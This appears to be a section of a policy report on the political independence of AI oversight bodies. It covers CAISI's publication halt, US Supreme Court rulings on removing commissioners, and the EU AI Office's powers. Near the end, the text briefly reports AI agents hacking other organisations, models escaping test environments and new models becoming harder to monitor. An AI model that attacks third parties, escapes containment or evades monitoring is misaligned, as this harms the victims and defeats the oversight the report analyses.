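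- **28 October:** DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI, which published it.

There may be others. The news section of CAISI's home page showed only the GLM-5.2 assessment on 24 November, so it is not a full record.

The two assessments are substantial. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. It rated the model's overall abilities on par with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its cyber abilities on par with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison did.

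The testers asked Kimi K3 to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also covers a test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's software. The best American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

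Readers can learn from this that some American models are much better at hacking than their best Chinese rival, but not which ones, because the joint assessment identifies them only as a group. The GLM-5.2 assessment names two American models, both at least four months old at the time. No published CAISI assessment of a new American model has turned up since the June instruction.

Outsiders don't know what rule explains this. The instruction may have covered only American models from the start, or the White House may have made exceptions for Chinese ones. Budd had praised this kind of comparison with China three weeks before the GLM-5.2 assessment appeared, but there is no evidence that his letter led to it. Either way, an administration that wants to show America's lead has a reason to release evidence of it, and less reason to release an assessment that embarrasses an American company or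 the agencies using its products.

The reported justification for CAISI's silence was that officials were implementing the executive order, but publication didn't resume after the White House finished the order's voluntary framework in early August. The order also tells agencies to *maintain* the classified tests, so implementation has no natural end and the White House decides when it is over. Cairncross's office has refused to release key documents on the framework, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

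DualChem points to a way around the halt, because a partner can publish shared work without using CAISI's website. The benchmark's 600 questions test how models handle chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were about 50% accurate on average and answered most questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale reported its own measurements, though, not what CAISI had found in confidential tests.

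Developers could also publish CAISI's findings in their own system cards, as they do with the UK institute's. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. According to Transformer, neither lists any found by CAISI. The reason might be the halt, a smaller team or different agreements with the companies.

### The missing censorship results

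The Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", which CAISI did in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the possible dangers to developers, consumers and national security. In his letter, Khanna (2026) objected that CAISI had since stopped publishing such results. This objection is the closest thing to a complaint about the content of CAISI's findings.

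The July reports fit his description. The stated scope of the full GLM-5.2 report, NIST (2026), is capabilities, security and safeguards, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber abilities. It is less clear why censorship results are missing. CAISI may have run the tests and withheld the results, or it may not have run them, because its superiors lost interest or because a small team had more urgent work. The words "as appropriate" in the government's plan allow it to leave the results out without departing from that plan. The omission is evidence that the reports have narrowed in subject, but there is no evidence that anybody rewrote a result.

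### Fall's resignation and the second renaming

On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. It gave no reason. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new NIST director, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also became acting director of CAISI. In a later letter, Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had "ousted" both Burns and Fall, but he also wrote that Fall had resigned. Without better evidence that Fall was forced out, it is safer to say that he resigned.

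Commerce expected to announce a permanent director within weeks but still hadn't done so more than three months later. This may be an ordinary delay, since the last two people who held the job lasted four days and three months, and it is probably hard to fill. During the vacancy, the political appointee who supervises CAISI also runs it, and CAISI has no head of its own who could object to an instruction or resign over one.

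In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence", and by the next day NIST had updated CAISI's careers page and its own general AI page, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). The National Science Foundation, a separate agency that funds research, has also adopted the term, in *Super Intelligence*. So the second renaming wasn't aimed at CAISI, whose published tasks are much the same as in 2025.

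### A reporting line to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it didn't identify. It cited two former government officials familiar with the continuing discussions, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about CAISI but pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and the risk study that Trump had commissioned.

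The same story calls CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which is wrong as a description of its legal position. CAISI has no law of its own, no protected director and no separate funding, and NIST places it under NIST's own director. It is independent in the sense that it doesn't belong to the companies whose models it tests, which may be what the reporter meant. NIST uses the word this way when it contrasts CAISI's "independent evaluations" of GLM-5.2 with the results Z.ai reported for its own model.

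An informal line to the White House matters even if CAISI was never independent of the president. The president could already reach its staff through Lutnick and the NIST director, but those two can ask for an instruction in writing, delay it or object to it, and each is another person who knows what happened. An informal line can bypass them both, and it leaves less of a record for Congress or a court to examine later.

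Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others in the AP story argue that closeness to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, given how little influence CAISI had over the decisions on Mythos and Fable. In Britain, the UK institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer counts such links among the reasons for the institute's influence. Access to a leader can make a warning more likely to reach him, but it doesn't help when he would prefer that nobody else heard it.

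### What is on the record

The evidence for these events is uneven. It relies most on unnamed sources for the least formal steps, which would also matter most to a government that wanted to hide something.

| Step | Documented | Rests on unnamed officials | Administration's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, June 2025 | Name, new mission | Nothing important | End limits on innovators; keep security standards |
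| Burns's removal, April 2026 | His departure after four days | White House request; link to the feud with Anthropic | None for the removal in these accounts; Commerce official called his successor temporary |
| Takedown of the agreements, May | The announcement; its absence from NIST's list by 4 June | White House instruction | None in public; reportedly to wait for the executive order |
| Publication halt, June | No published assessment of a new American model found since; Budd's objection | Instruction from Cairncross and others | Reportedly to last while officials implemented the order; on record, only "a whole-of-government effort" |
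| Fall's resignation, July | Commerce's confirmation | Claim that the post was always temporary | No reason given |
| Renaming, autumn 2026 | New name across agencies | Nothing important | Trump's order on terminology |
| Informal reporting line, by November | White House gave no specific answer | The request itself | None |

The unnamed accounts deserve some weight, because the Journal and the Associated Press are careful organisations and Huston had a chance to deny the June instruction but didn't. Still, people who lose an internal struggle have reasons to describe it unkindly, and the Journal reports that some officials were upset with Cairncross. Its account of what he told CAISI to do is therefore more reliable than its account of his motives.

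### How the control worked

Beyond the dismissal, the White House also told CAISI what it could publish and had an announcement taken down, if the reports are right. The executive order moved the leading role in cyber testing to the NSA, and the administration made major decisions about particular models with little regard to CAISI's results. CAISI's budget of $10 million made it easy to sideline, but there's no evidence that anyone cut the budget as a punishment.

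The administration did not close CAISI or stop its tests, and nobody is known to have altered one of its findings. This is only partly reassuring, because a government that controls publication seldom needs to change a result when it can withhold it. Some people outside the White House could notice a falsified finding, since the UK institute holds its own data from joint tests and developers know a good deal about their own models. Neither the institute nor any developer is known to have claimed that a finding was falsified.

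Two proposals in Congress would write CAISI into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would codify its current role, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. One section would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, where it would license the organisations that audit developers. Transformer argues that codifying CAISI would help to insulate it from political influence. A law that only listed CAISI's tasks would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would still have left the White House free to remove Burns and to keep assessments off the website. To prevent such actions, Congress would have to restrict dismissals and require publication, and the Supreme Court's decision of June 2026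 in *Trump v. Slaughter* has made restricting dismissals much harder.

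## Can the US president dismiss the members of an independent commission?

The president can dismiss the members of almost every independent commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason. The Court's reasoning probably applies to dozens of other commissions. The clearest exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose governors the Court protected in a separate decision the same day.

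Members of an independent commission used to have a protection that CAISI's directors lacked, because the president couldn't dismiss them over a disagreement. Commissioners are "principal officers", who run an agency and have no superior except the president. Below them are ordinary employees and "inferior officers", who hold some government power but answer to a principal officer.

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints principal officers and how Congress can impeach them, but it has no other rule on dismissal. The Supreme Court has had to infer one from the document's structure, and its answer has changed over the past century.

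### The postmaster and the trade commissioner

The first landmark case concerned Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon. President Woodrow Wilson fired him without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required, and Myers sued for his unpaid salary. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled against him. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, reasoned that a president must see that the laws are faithfully executed and can't do this alone, so he must be able to remove subordinates for whom he can no longer be responsible. Because the 1876 law did not limit the president's reasons for dismissing someone, *Myers* left open whether Congress could require a good reason.

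That question reached the Court nine years later. Congress had created the FTC in 1914 to prevent unfair methods of competition. It gave the commission five members with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, and let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to replace William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, with someone more sympathetic to his New Deal. When Humphrey refused to resign, Roosevelt fired him in a one-line letter that mentioned none of the three causes. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his lost salary.

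In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the justices unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. They called the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", because it filled in the details of a law for Congress and helped the courts choose remedies. On that view the commission held no executive power, so *Myers* did not apply. The justices also gave the practical reason that someone who holds office only as long as another person wishes "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" from that person.

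Congress went on to create dozens of agencies on this model, but their members were never simply neutral experts. Humphrey was protected from the president but was not very independent of industry. He had joined the FTC after a failed run for the Senate, and he had close connections with lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed.

### How the exception shrank

The 1935 ruling depended on the claim that the FTC had no executive power, which later decisions made hard to believe. The FTC sues people for breaking the law and regulates private conduct under powers delegated by Congress. The Court treated the first as a job for the executive in 1976, and said the same of the second in 1983.

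*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) is the closest precedent for checking a government from inside. It concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated alleged crimes by senior executive officials. The Court voted seven to one to uphold a law that protected the counsel from dismissal without cause. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the protection did not interfere unduly with the president's constitutional role, because the president still had enough control over an inferior officer with a limited task. But he conceded in a footnote that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive "at least to some degree", which weakened *Humphrey's Executor* without overruling it.

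*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for cause. The Court accepted that the president could dismiss the SEC's own commissioners only for cause, but it struck down the second layer of protection, which covered the board's members. The SEC's statute, however, contains no formal protection from dismissal. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in 2026 that its commissioners had generally behaved independently anyway, so a custom that presidents respected had protected them as a law would have.

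In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) the Court ruled that the president must be able to dismiss the single director of a consumer finance regulator at will. It said the president can generally remove officers without restriction, except for members of expert commissions such as the FTC and certain inferior officers. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by two colleagues, suggested that Congress could fix the constitutional problem by turning the bureau into a commission. In 2026 Roberts wrote the opinion that ruled out this option.

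### The dismissals of 2025

After returning to office in January 2025, President Trump dismissed dozens of commissioners whom statutes protected from removal without cause. His administration had concluded that these protections were unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research body, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Members of at least eight agencies sued.

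Trump inherited an FTC with three Democrats and two Republicans. He made Andrew Ferguson, one of the Republicans, chair. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. In March he fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse either of neglecting their duties. He had nominated Slaughter himself in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously.

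Lower courts followed the 1935 precedent. Federal judges ordered the government to reinstate Slaughter and Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, and the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend either order. The Supreme Court suspended both. In Wilcox's case, it thought the government was likely to show that her board exercised considerable executive power. It also thought that letting a dismissed officer keep using executive power risked more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed officer from doing her job.

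These interim orders did not settle any constitutional question, but they kept Slaughter out of office for the rest of her case, while the precedent protecting her was still formally in force. A protection that courts enforce only after a year or more is of little use to a commissioner who has an urgent finding to act on. The Court did, however, let Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, continue working while she challenged her dismissal.

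### What the Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Roberts's argument starts from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. Most states in the 1780s had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent. The framers considered a similar arrangement and rejected it, partly because members of a council can blame one another when something goes wrong. They expected the president to have help from officers, whom Alexander Hamilton described as "assistants or deputies" under the president's supervision. If these officers could use the president's power against his wishes, Roberts argued, the country would in effect have several executives. He concluded that the design requires the president to have the power to dismiss them at will, even though the text doesn't mention it.

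He found support for this in the first Congress. In 1789 the House of Representatives debated a bill to create a Department of Foreign Affairs, and its members disagreed about who could remove the department's head. Some thought the Senate had to consent, because it had consented to the appointment. Others thought Congress could arrange removal however it liked. James Madison's group argued that the Constitution gave the president the power of removal and that Congress had no right to reduce it.

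The draft bill stated that the secretary was "to be removable by the President". Madison's allies had this clause deleted because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power. They replaced it with a clause on who would keep the department's papers "whenever" the president removed the secretary, which implied that the president already had the power. Congress used the same approach for the departments of War and the Treasury. Roberts treats this "Decision of 1789" as settling the matter, and cites early presidents and jurists who accepted it.

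Roberts needed only three pages to apply this reasoning to the FTC. The commission enforces about 80 statutes. It writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues on behalf of the United States. In 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in one such suit. Roberts classed all three activities as executive and concluded that the president must control the people who carry them out.

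Roberts then turned to *Humphrey's Executor*. He first read it narrowly, as a ruling about agencies with no executive power, which would make it irrelevant to the modern FTC. He then added, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it." He thought that it was poorly reasoned and out of step with later cases, and that nobody knew how to apply it. Lower courts disagreed about whether it covered every commission, only those with a balance between the parties, or only those with little executive power. Congress had relied on the ruling for 90 years, but he thought this gave Congress no legitimate claim because it had used the ruling to take power that belonged to the president.

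The decision doesn't abolish any agency. In earlier cases the Court struck down only the invalid removal clause and left the rest of the law in place, and Roberts defended that approach. A commission therefore keeps all the powers Congress gave it, but its members lose the protection against dismissal that persuaded many legislators to grant those powers.

### The dissenters' case

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought *Humphrey's Executor* should have decided the case, because that earlier decision concerned the same clause in the same statute. She also disputed almost every step of the majority's historical argument.

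The Constitution spells out only one removal power, impeachment, and gives it to Congress, which also creates the offices. Sotomayor argued that "executive power" did not include an unlimited power of dismissal when the states ratified the Constitution, because Parliament often restricted the English Crown's ability to remove even senior officials. Hamilton wrote, while urging the states to ratify, that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts replied that scholars still debate whether "displace" meant remove or replace, and that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the executive power.

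Roberts and Sotomayor disagree most sharply about what the House decided in 1789. In Sotomayor's reading, it decided only that the president could dismiss a secretary without the Senate's consent. No version of the bill said that Congress could not limit his reasons. Roberts answered that the two questions are the same, because if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict the president's power to pardon.

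The dissent seems to describe the House debate more accurately. Sotomayor cites the scholar Saikrishna Prakash, whose later work Roberts relies on, for the view that the 1789 decision did not deny Congress the authority to modify the president's removal power. But the majority's argument doesn't depend on the debate alone. The main question is whether the removal power is complete in itself, like the pardon power, or a default that applies until Congress sets another rule, and the record of 1789 is compatible with both views.

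Practice after 1789 is mixed too. In 1790 Congress created the Sinking Fund Commission to manage the national debt, and two of its five members were the vice president and the chief justice, whom the president could not fire from those posts. Roberts thinks the president could have removed them from the commission, but Sotomayor found no evidence that any president did. It is fairly clear that Congress passed few limits on removal before 1887, when it gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways, the protection it later copied for the FTC. The majority sees the long gap as evidence that Congress lacked the power. The dissenters reply that Congress doesn't lose a power by leaving it unused.

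Sotomayor also argued that the other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A president can defeat a rule on party balance by firing everyone from the other party, and with enough dismissals he could reduce a commission to its chair. Her list of agencies that will probably come under direct presidential control includes:

- the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees energy supply
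- the Consumer Product Safety Commission
- the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters
- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission
- the Merit Systems Protection Board, which safeguards the integrity of the civil service.

Several of these bodies receive or investigate reports about dangerous technology, so they are the natural American models for an AI safety regulator. The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service says similar clauses at other commissions are on "precarious legal footing".

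### What the Court left open

Roberts listed several questions that the ruling does not decide. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this part, which therefore has five votes.

Offices without executive power are the most relevant to reporting. In 1976 the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress to legislate. Roberts repeated the distinction and accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. The members of a new body that only collected reports and informed Congress might therefore be protected from dismissal. The Court has not said how much more such a body could do before its work became executive, but fining a developer for failing to report would almost certainly count as executive work.

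Roberts also did not extend the ruling to courts that Congress created outside the ordinary judicial branch, such as the Tax Court. Sotomayor found this hard to reconcile with his reasoning, since earlier decisions treat rulings by executive branch officials as an exercise of executive power.

The opinion also does not settle how far Congress can protect inferior officers and civil servants from removal. A precedent from 1886 lets Congress protect inferior officers whom a department head appoints, and *Morrison* extended protection to the independent counsel. The Court overruled neither. But in *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), Jones Day expects litigants to argue that the president's removal power reaches these officials too. According to Sotomayor, the government did not deny at the hearing that the logic of its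 position extends to inferior officers. The people who analyse test results and incident notices mostly work at these lower levels, so their protection may matter more for frontier AI reports than that of the commissioners.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

*Trump v. Cook* began in August 2025, when Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, citing allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Mueller (2026), in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor*, calls the allegations unproven. Governors serve for 14 years unless the president removes them "for cause", and Cook's term runs until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

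The Court let her stay in office by five votes to four. Roberts wrote this opinion as well, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three *Slaughter* dissenters. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out what the majority decided:

- **Courts can review the dismissal.** The government had argued that only the president could judge whether he had cause.
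- **The president must give notice and a hearing.** The hearing may be on paper, but the governor must have a chance to answer the charges with argument and evidence. Cook had not had one.
- **A court can keep a governor in office while the case continues** if she meets the usual conditions for an interim order. The government had argued that any remedy, probably unpaid salary, should wait until the end.
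- **The protection itself is constitutional.**

The last point is based on history. The first Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, and a later Congress chartered a similar one in 1816. Roberts took this as evidence that the founding generation wanted to protect monetary policy from political interference, and he placed the Federal Reserve in the same tradition. Sotomayor, who voted with him in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why only bodies that influence monetary policy should benefit from this history.

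The Court left it to the lower courts to decide whether Trump can remove Cook. It was ruling on a request to suspend an interim order, before any court had established the facts, and Trump could still succeed if he follows the procedure and shows adequate cause. The majority didn't fully define "cause". The government's definition would have covered any concern about a person's conduct or fitness, while Cook's followed the usual statutory list of faults. The majority rejected the first as too lenient and the second as too strict. Whether there is cause will depend partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to a governor's duties.

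The constitutional protection of Federal Reserve governors from dismissal also looks less secure than the word "constitutional" suggests. The government had not challenged the protection, so the two sides never argued the point fully. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought that the question lay outside the case and that the majority's reasoning was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Of the other four members of the *Slaughter* majority, Thomas would strike down the protection if he reached the question, while Barrett, Samuel Alito and Gorsuch objected mainly to deciding so much so early. The Federal Reserve can already seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, and Jones Day adds that it is still unclear how much executive power it may exercise while its governors keep their protection.

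The Congressional Research Service infers from the two rulings that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when another agency claims protection from dismissal. An AI commission would have trouble finding one, because the early republic had banks but nothing much like a regulator of dangerous technology.

### Control without dismissal

Presidents had ways to influence commissions before they could fire the members. In February 2025, a month before he dismissed Slaughter, Trump signed Executive Order 14215. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had for decades reviewed executive departments' proposed actions if they would have significant economic effects. The order extended this review to many independent agencies, as Gorsuch noted in his separate opinion in *Slaughter*. As he described it, the review would more readily cover a rule requiring AI developers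 to report incidents than a decision to open one investigation.

Before June 2026, a commissioner who resisted the review could cite a statute that protected her job. Now the president can dismiss her for resisting, which makes the same order much more powerful.

The president also chooses the FTC's chair, and the White House can use the budget process to influence agencies' policies. Sotomayor cited these powers to show that commissions were already accountable even if the president couldn't dismiss their members at will, and noted that the FTC's priorities had changed from one administration to the next. She was probably right, but the same evidence shows that protection from dismissal never made a commission fully independent of the president.

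The administration has also weakened job protections for career staff below the commissioners. Civil service law normally protects these staff from arbitrary dismissal, but it exempts posts that involve making or advocating policy. In 2026 the government applied this exemption to tens of thousands of additional positions, in both executive and independent agencies. An analyst in one of these posts now has less protection when putting an unwelcome conclusion in writing.

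Gorsuch agreed with the majority that the president must control the commissions, but he warned about the powers this would give the president. Congress let the commissions write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, perhaps because it believed they would be independent. Gorsuch suggested that a company that displeased the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a new rule from another and proceedings at a third. Congress could take the powers back, but probably only by overriding a veto. An AI developer deciding how candid to be in a report has to consider all of these agencies.

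### The FTC and AI developers

The FTC opened an inquiry into AI developers in 2026. Unlike CAISI or the agencies that run the classified review, it has statutory powers to investigate businesses and can take them to court itself. Of the federal bodies discussed so far, it is the best equipped to act on what it learns. Applying the five tests to the law before and after *Slaughter* shows more clearly how the FTC's position has changed.

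| Test | Under the 1935 precedent | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the members? | The president, for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | The president, for any reason |
| Who can give instructions? | The president chose the chair but could not dismiss a commissioner for refusing an order | The president, who can dismiss a commissioner for refusing |
| Who decides on publication? | The commissioners | The commissioners, whom the president can replace |
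| Who can start enforcement? | The commission, in its own proceedings or in court | The commission, as before |
| Who can abolish or bypass it? | Congress can abolish it | Congress can abolish it, and the president can also empty its seats |

The FTC has kept its powers over companies, and the inquiry shows it is willing to question AI developers. There is less reason to expect it to pursue a finding that would embarrass the White House. At the time of the ruling only two commissioners remained, both Republicans, and they had seen the president dismiss two colleagues over his administration's priorities. Ferguson also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force. If a developer's records implicated another member, he would have to investigate someone he works with.

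None of this proves that the FTC has protected anyone. Slaughter and Bedoya did not lose their jobs over AI, and nobody has shown that the White House told the commission to start, drop or redirect its AI inquiry. Ferguson's two roles may help the inquiry if other agencies share what they know about the companies. The commission has not faced a public test in which an AI investigation led towards the president.

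Even under the old rule, Trump's opponents would not have controlled the inquiry. Khan's resignation left two commissioners from each party, and Republicans would have had a majority of three to two once the Senate confirmed Trump's choice for her seat. But the opposition lost two commissioners who could examine the evidence, vote against closing a case and explain their disagreement in public. They could not have forced an investigation of the government, but they would have made it harder to drop one without the public noticing.

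Even with full protection from dismissal, the FTC's commissioners would have had a more basic limitation, because the statutes they enforce are directed at businesses. If officials ordered an AI system for unlawful surveillance, the commission might be able to act against the developer for deceiving its customers, but another body would have to deal with the officials.

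## How far is the EU AI Office protected from political leaders?

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. No national leader can dismiss the officials who read frontier AI developers' reports there, and the EU treaties forbid governments to give the Commission instructions. The Office has much less protection from the Commission itself. Its staff answer to a commissioner, and the commissioners decide together whether to act on what developers report. The same commissioners negotiate trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based, and are trying to build a European AI industry.

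The Commission's 27 members, one from each EU country, share responsibility for its decisions, whereas the US president alone controls the federal executive. A leader who wanted to block a fine would need other members to agree, but could more easily stop a case before it reached them.

### What developers send to Brussels

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against attackers, and report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay.

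The 2025 Code of Practice gives companies that sign it deadlines for these duties. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A signatory must give the Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

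Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act sets the maximum at whichever is higher. A developer can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

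### The first requests for information

The Office first used these powers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That is too late, because a spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

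Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Other accounts give 30 as the total for both sets, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies. She said the Commission had left out some developers because it had recently been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

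The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Where the Office supervises AI *systems*, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading answer. For general-purpose *models*, Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a developer for not complying with a request. Every company replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, so the difference didn't matter in practice.

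The Commission's language sharpened after further incidents with OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other organisations. "Investigating" is too strong if it means formal proceedings. On 9 November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission always starts by requesting information and could also open investigations.

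The Commission had already sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk). Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports but that these did not give her complete information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the developers did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

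The companies may also have had no duty to report some of these incidents. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover models that escape during internal tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official disagreed, arguing that the rules begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The official's reading fits the Act's purpose, since an attack harms its victim whether or not the model is on the market. But the text exempts the activity of testing, and a court might find that a test remains exempt even if the model escapes. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* found no breach or penalty as of October, and there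 has been no sign of one since.

Four months without a penalty is weak evidence of reluctance, since the Commission took about two years to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office's capacity is a more immediate concern. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety before the new powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In November, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including how much computing power a developer used.

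### A unit inside a department

The European Commission created the Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The decision places the Office inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's technology department, and makes it subject to the department's annual plan. Its officials come from the department's existing staff "in the light of budgetary constraints", and its operating money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU funding scheme. The decision doesn't give the Office legal personality, which would let it hold rights and go to court in its own name. It also doesn't mention a head, so it sets no term of office or grounds for dismissal.

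The AI Act, adopted later the same year, did not change this. Article 3 defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Under Article 64, the Commission must develop expertise in AI "through the AI Office". Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office, but preserves the Commission's power to organise itself. The power to impose fines under Article 101 also belongs to the Commission, so the Office can prepare a decision to fine a developer, but the decision is for the commissioners to make.

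The Commission could therefore merge the Office's units, replace its managers or reduce its staff without asking the legislature. But even if it closed the Office, the Commission would still have a legal duty to supervise developers. Only the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, could remove that duty, so the Office's task is better protected than CAISI is.

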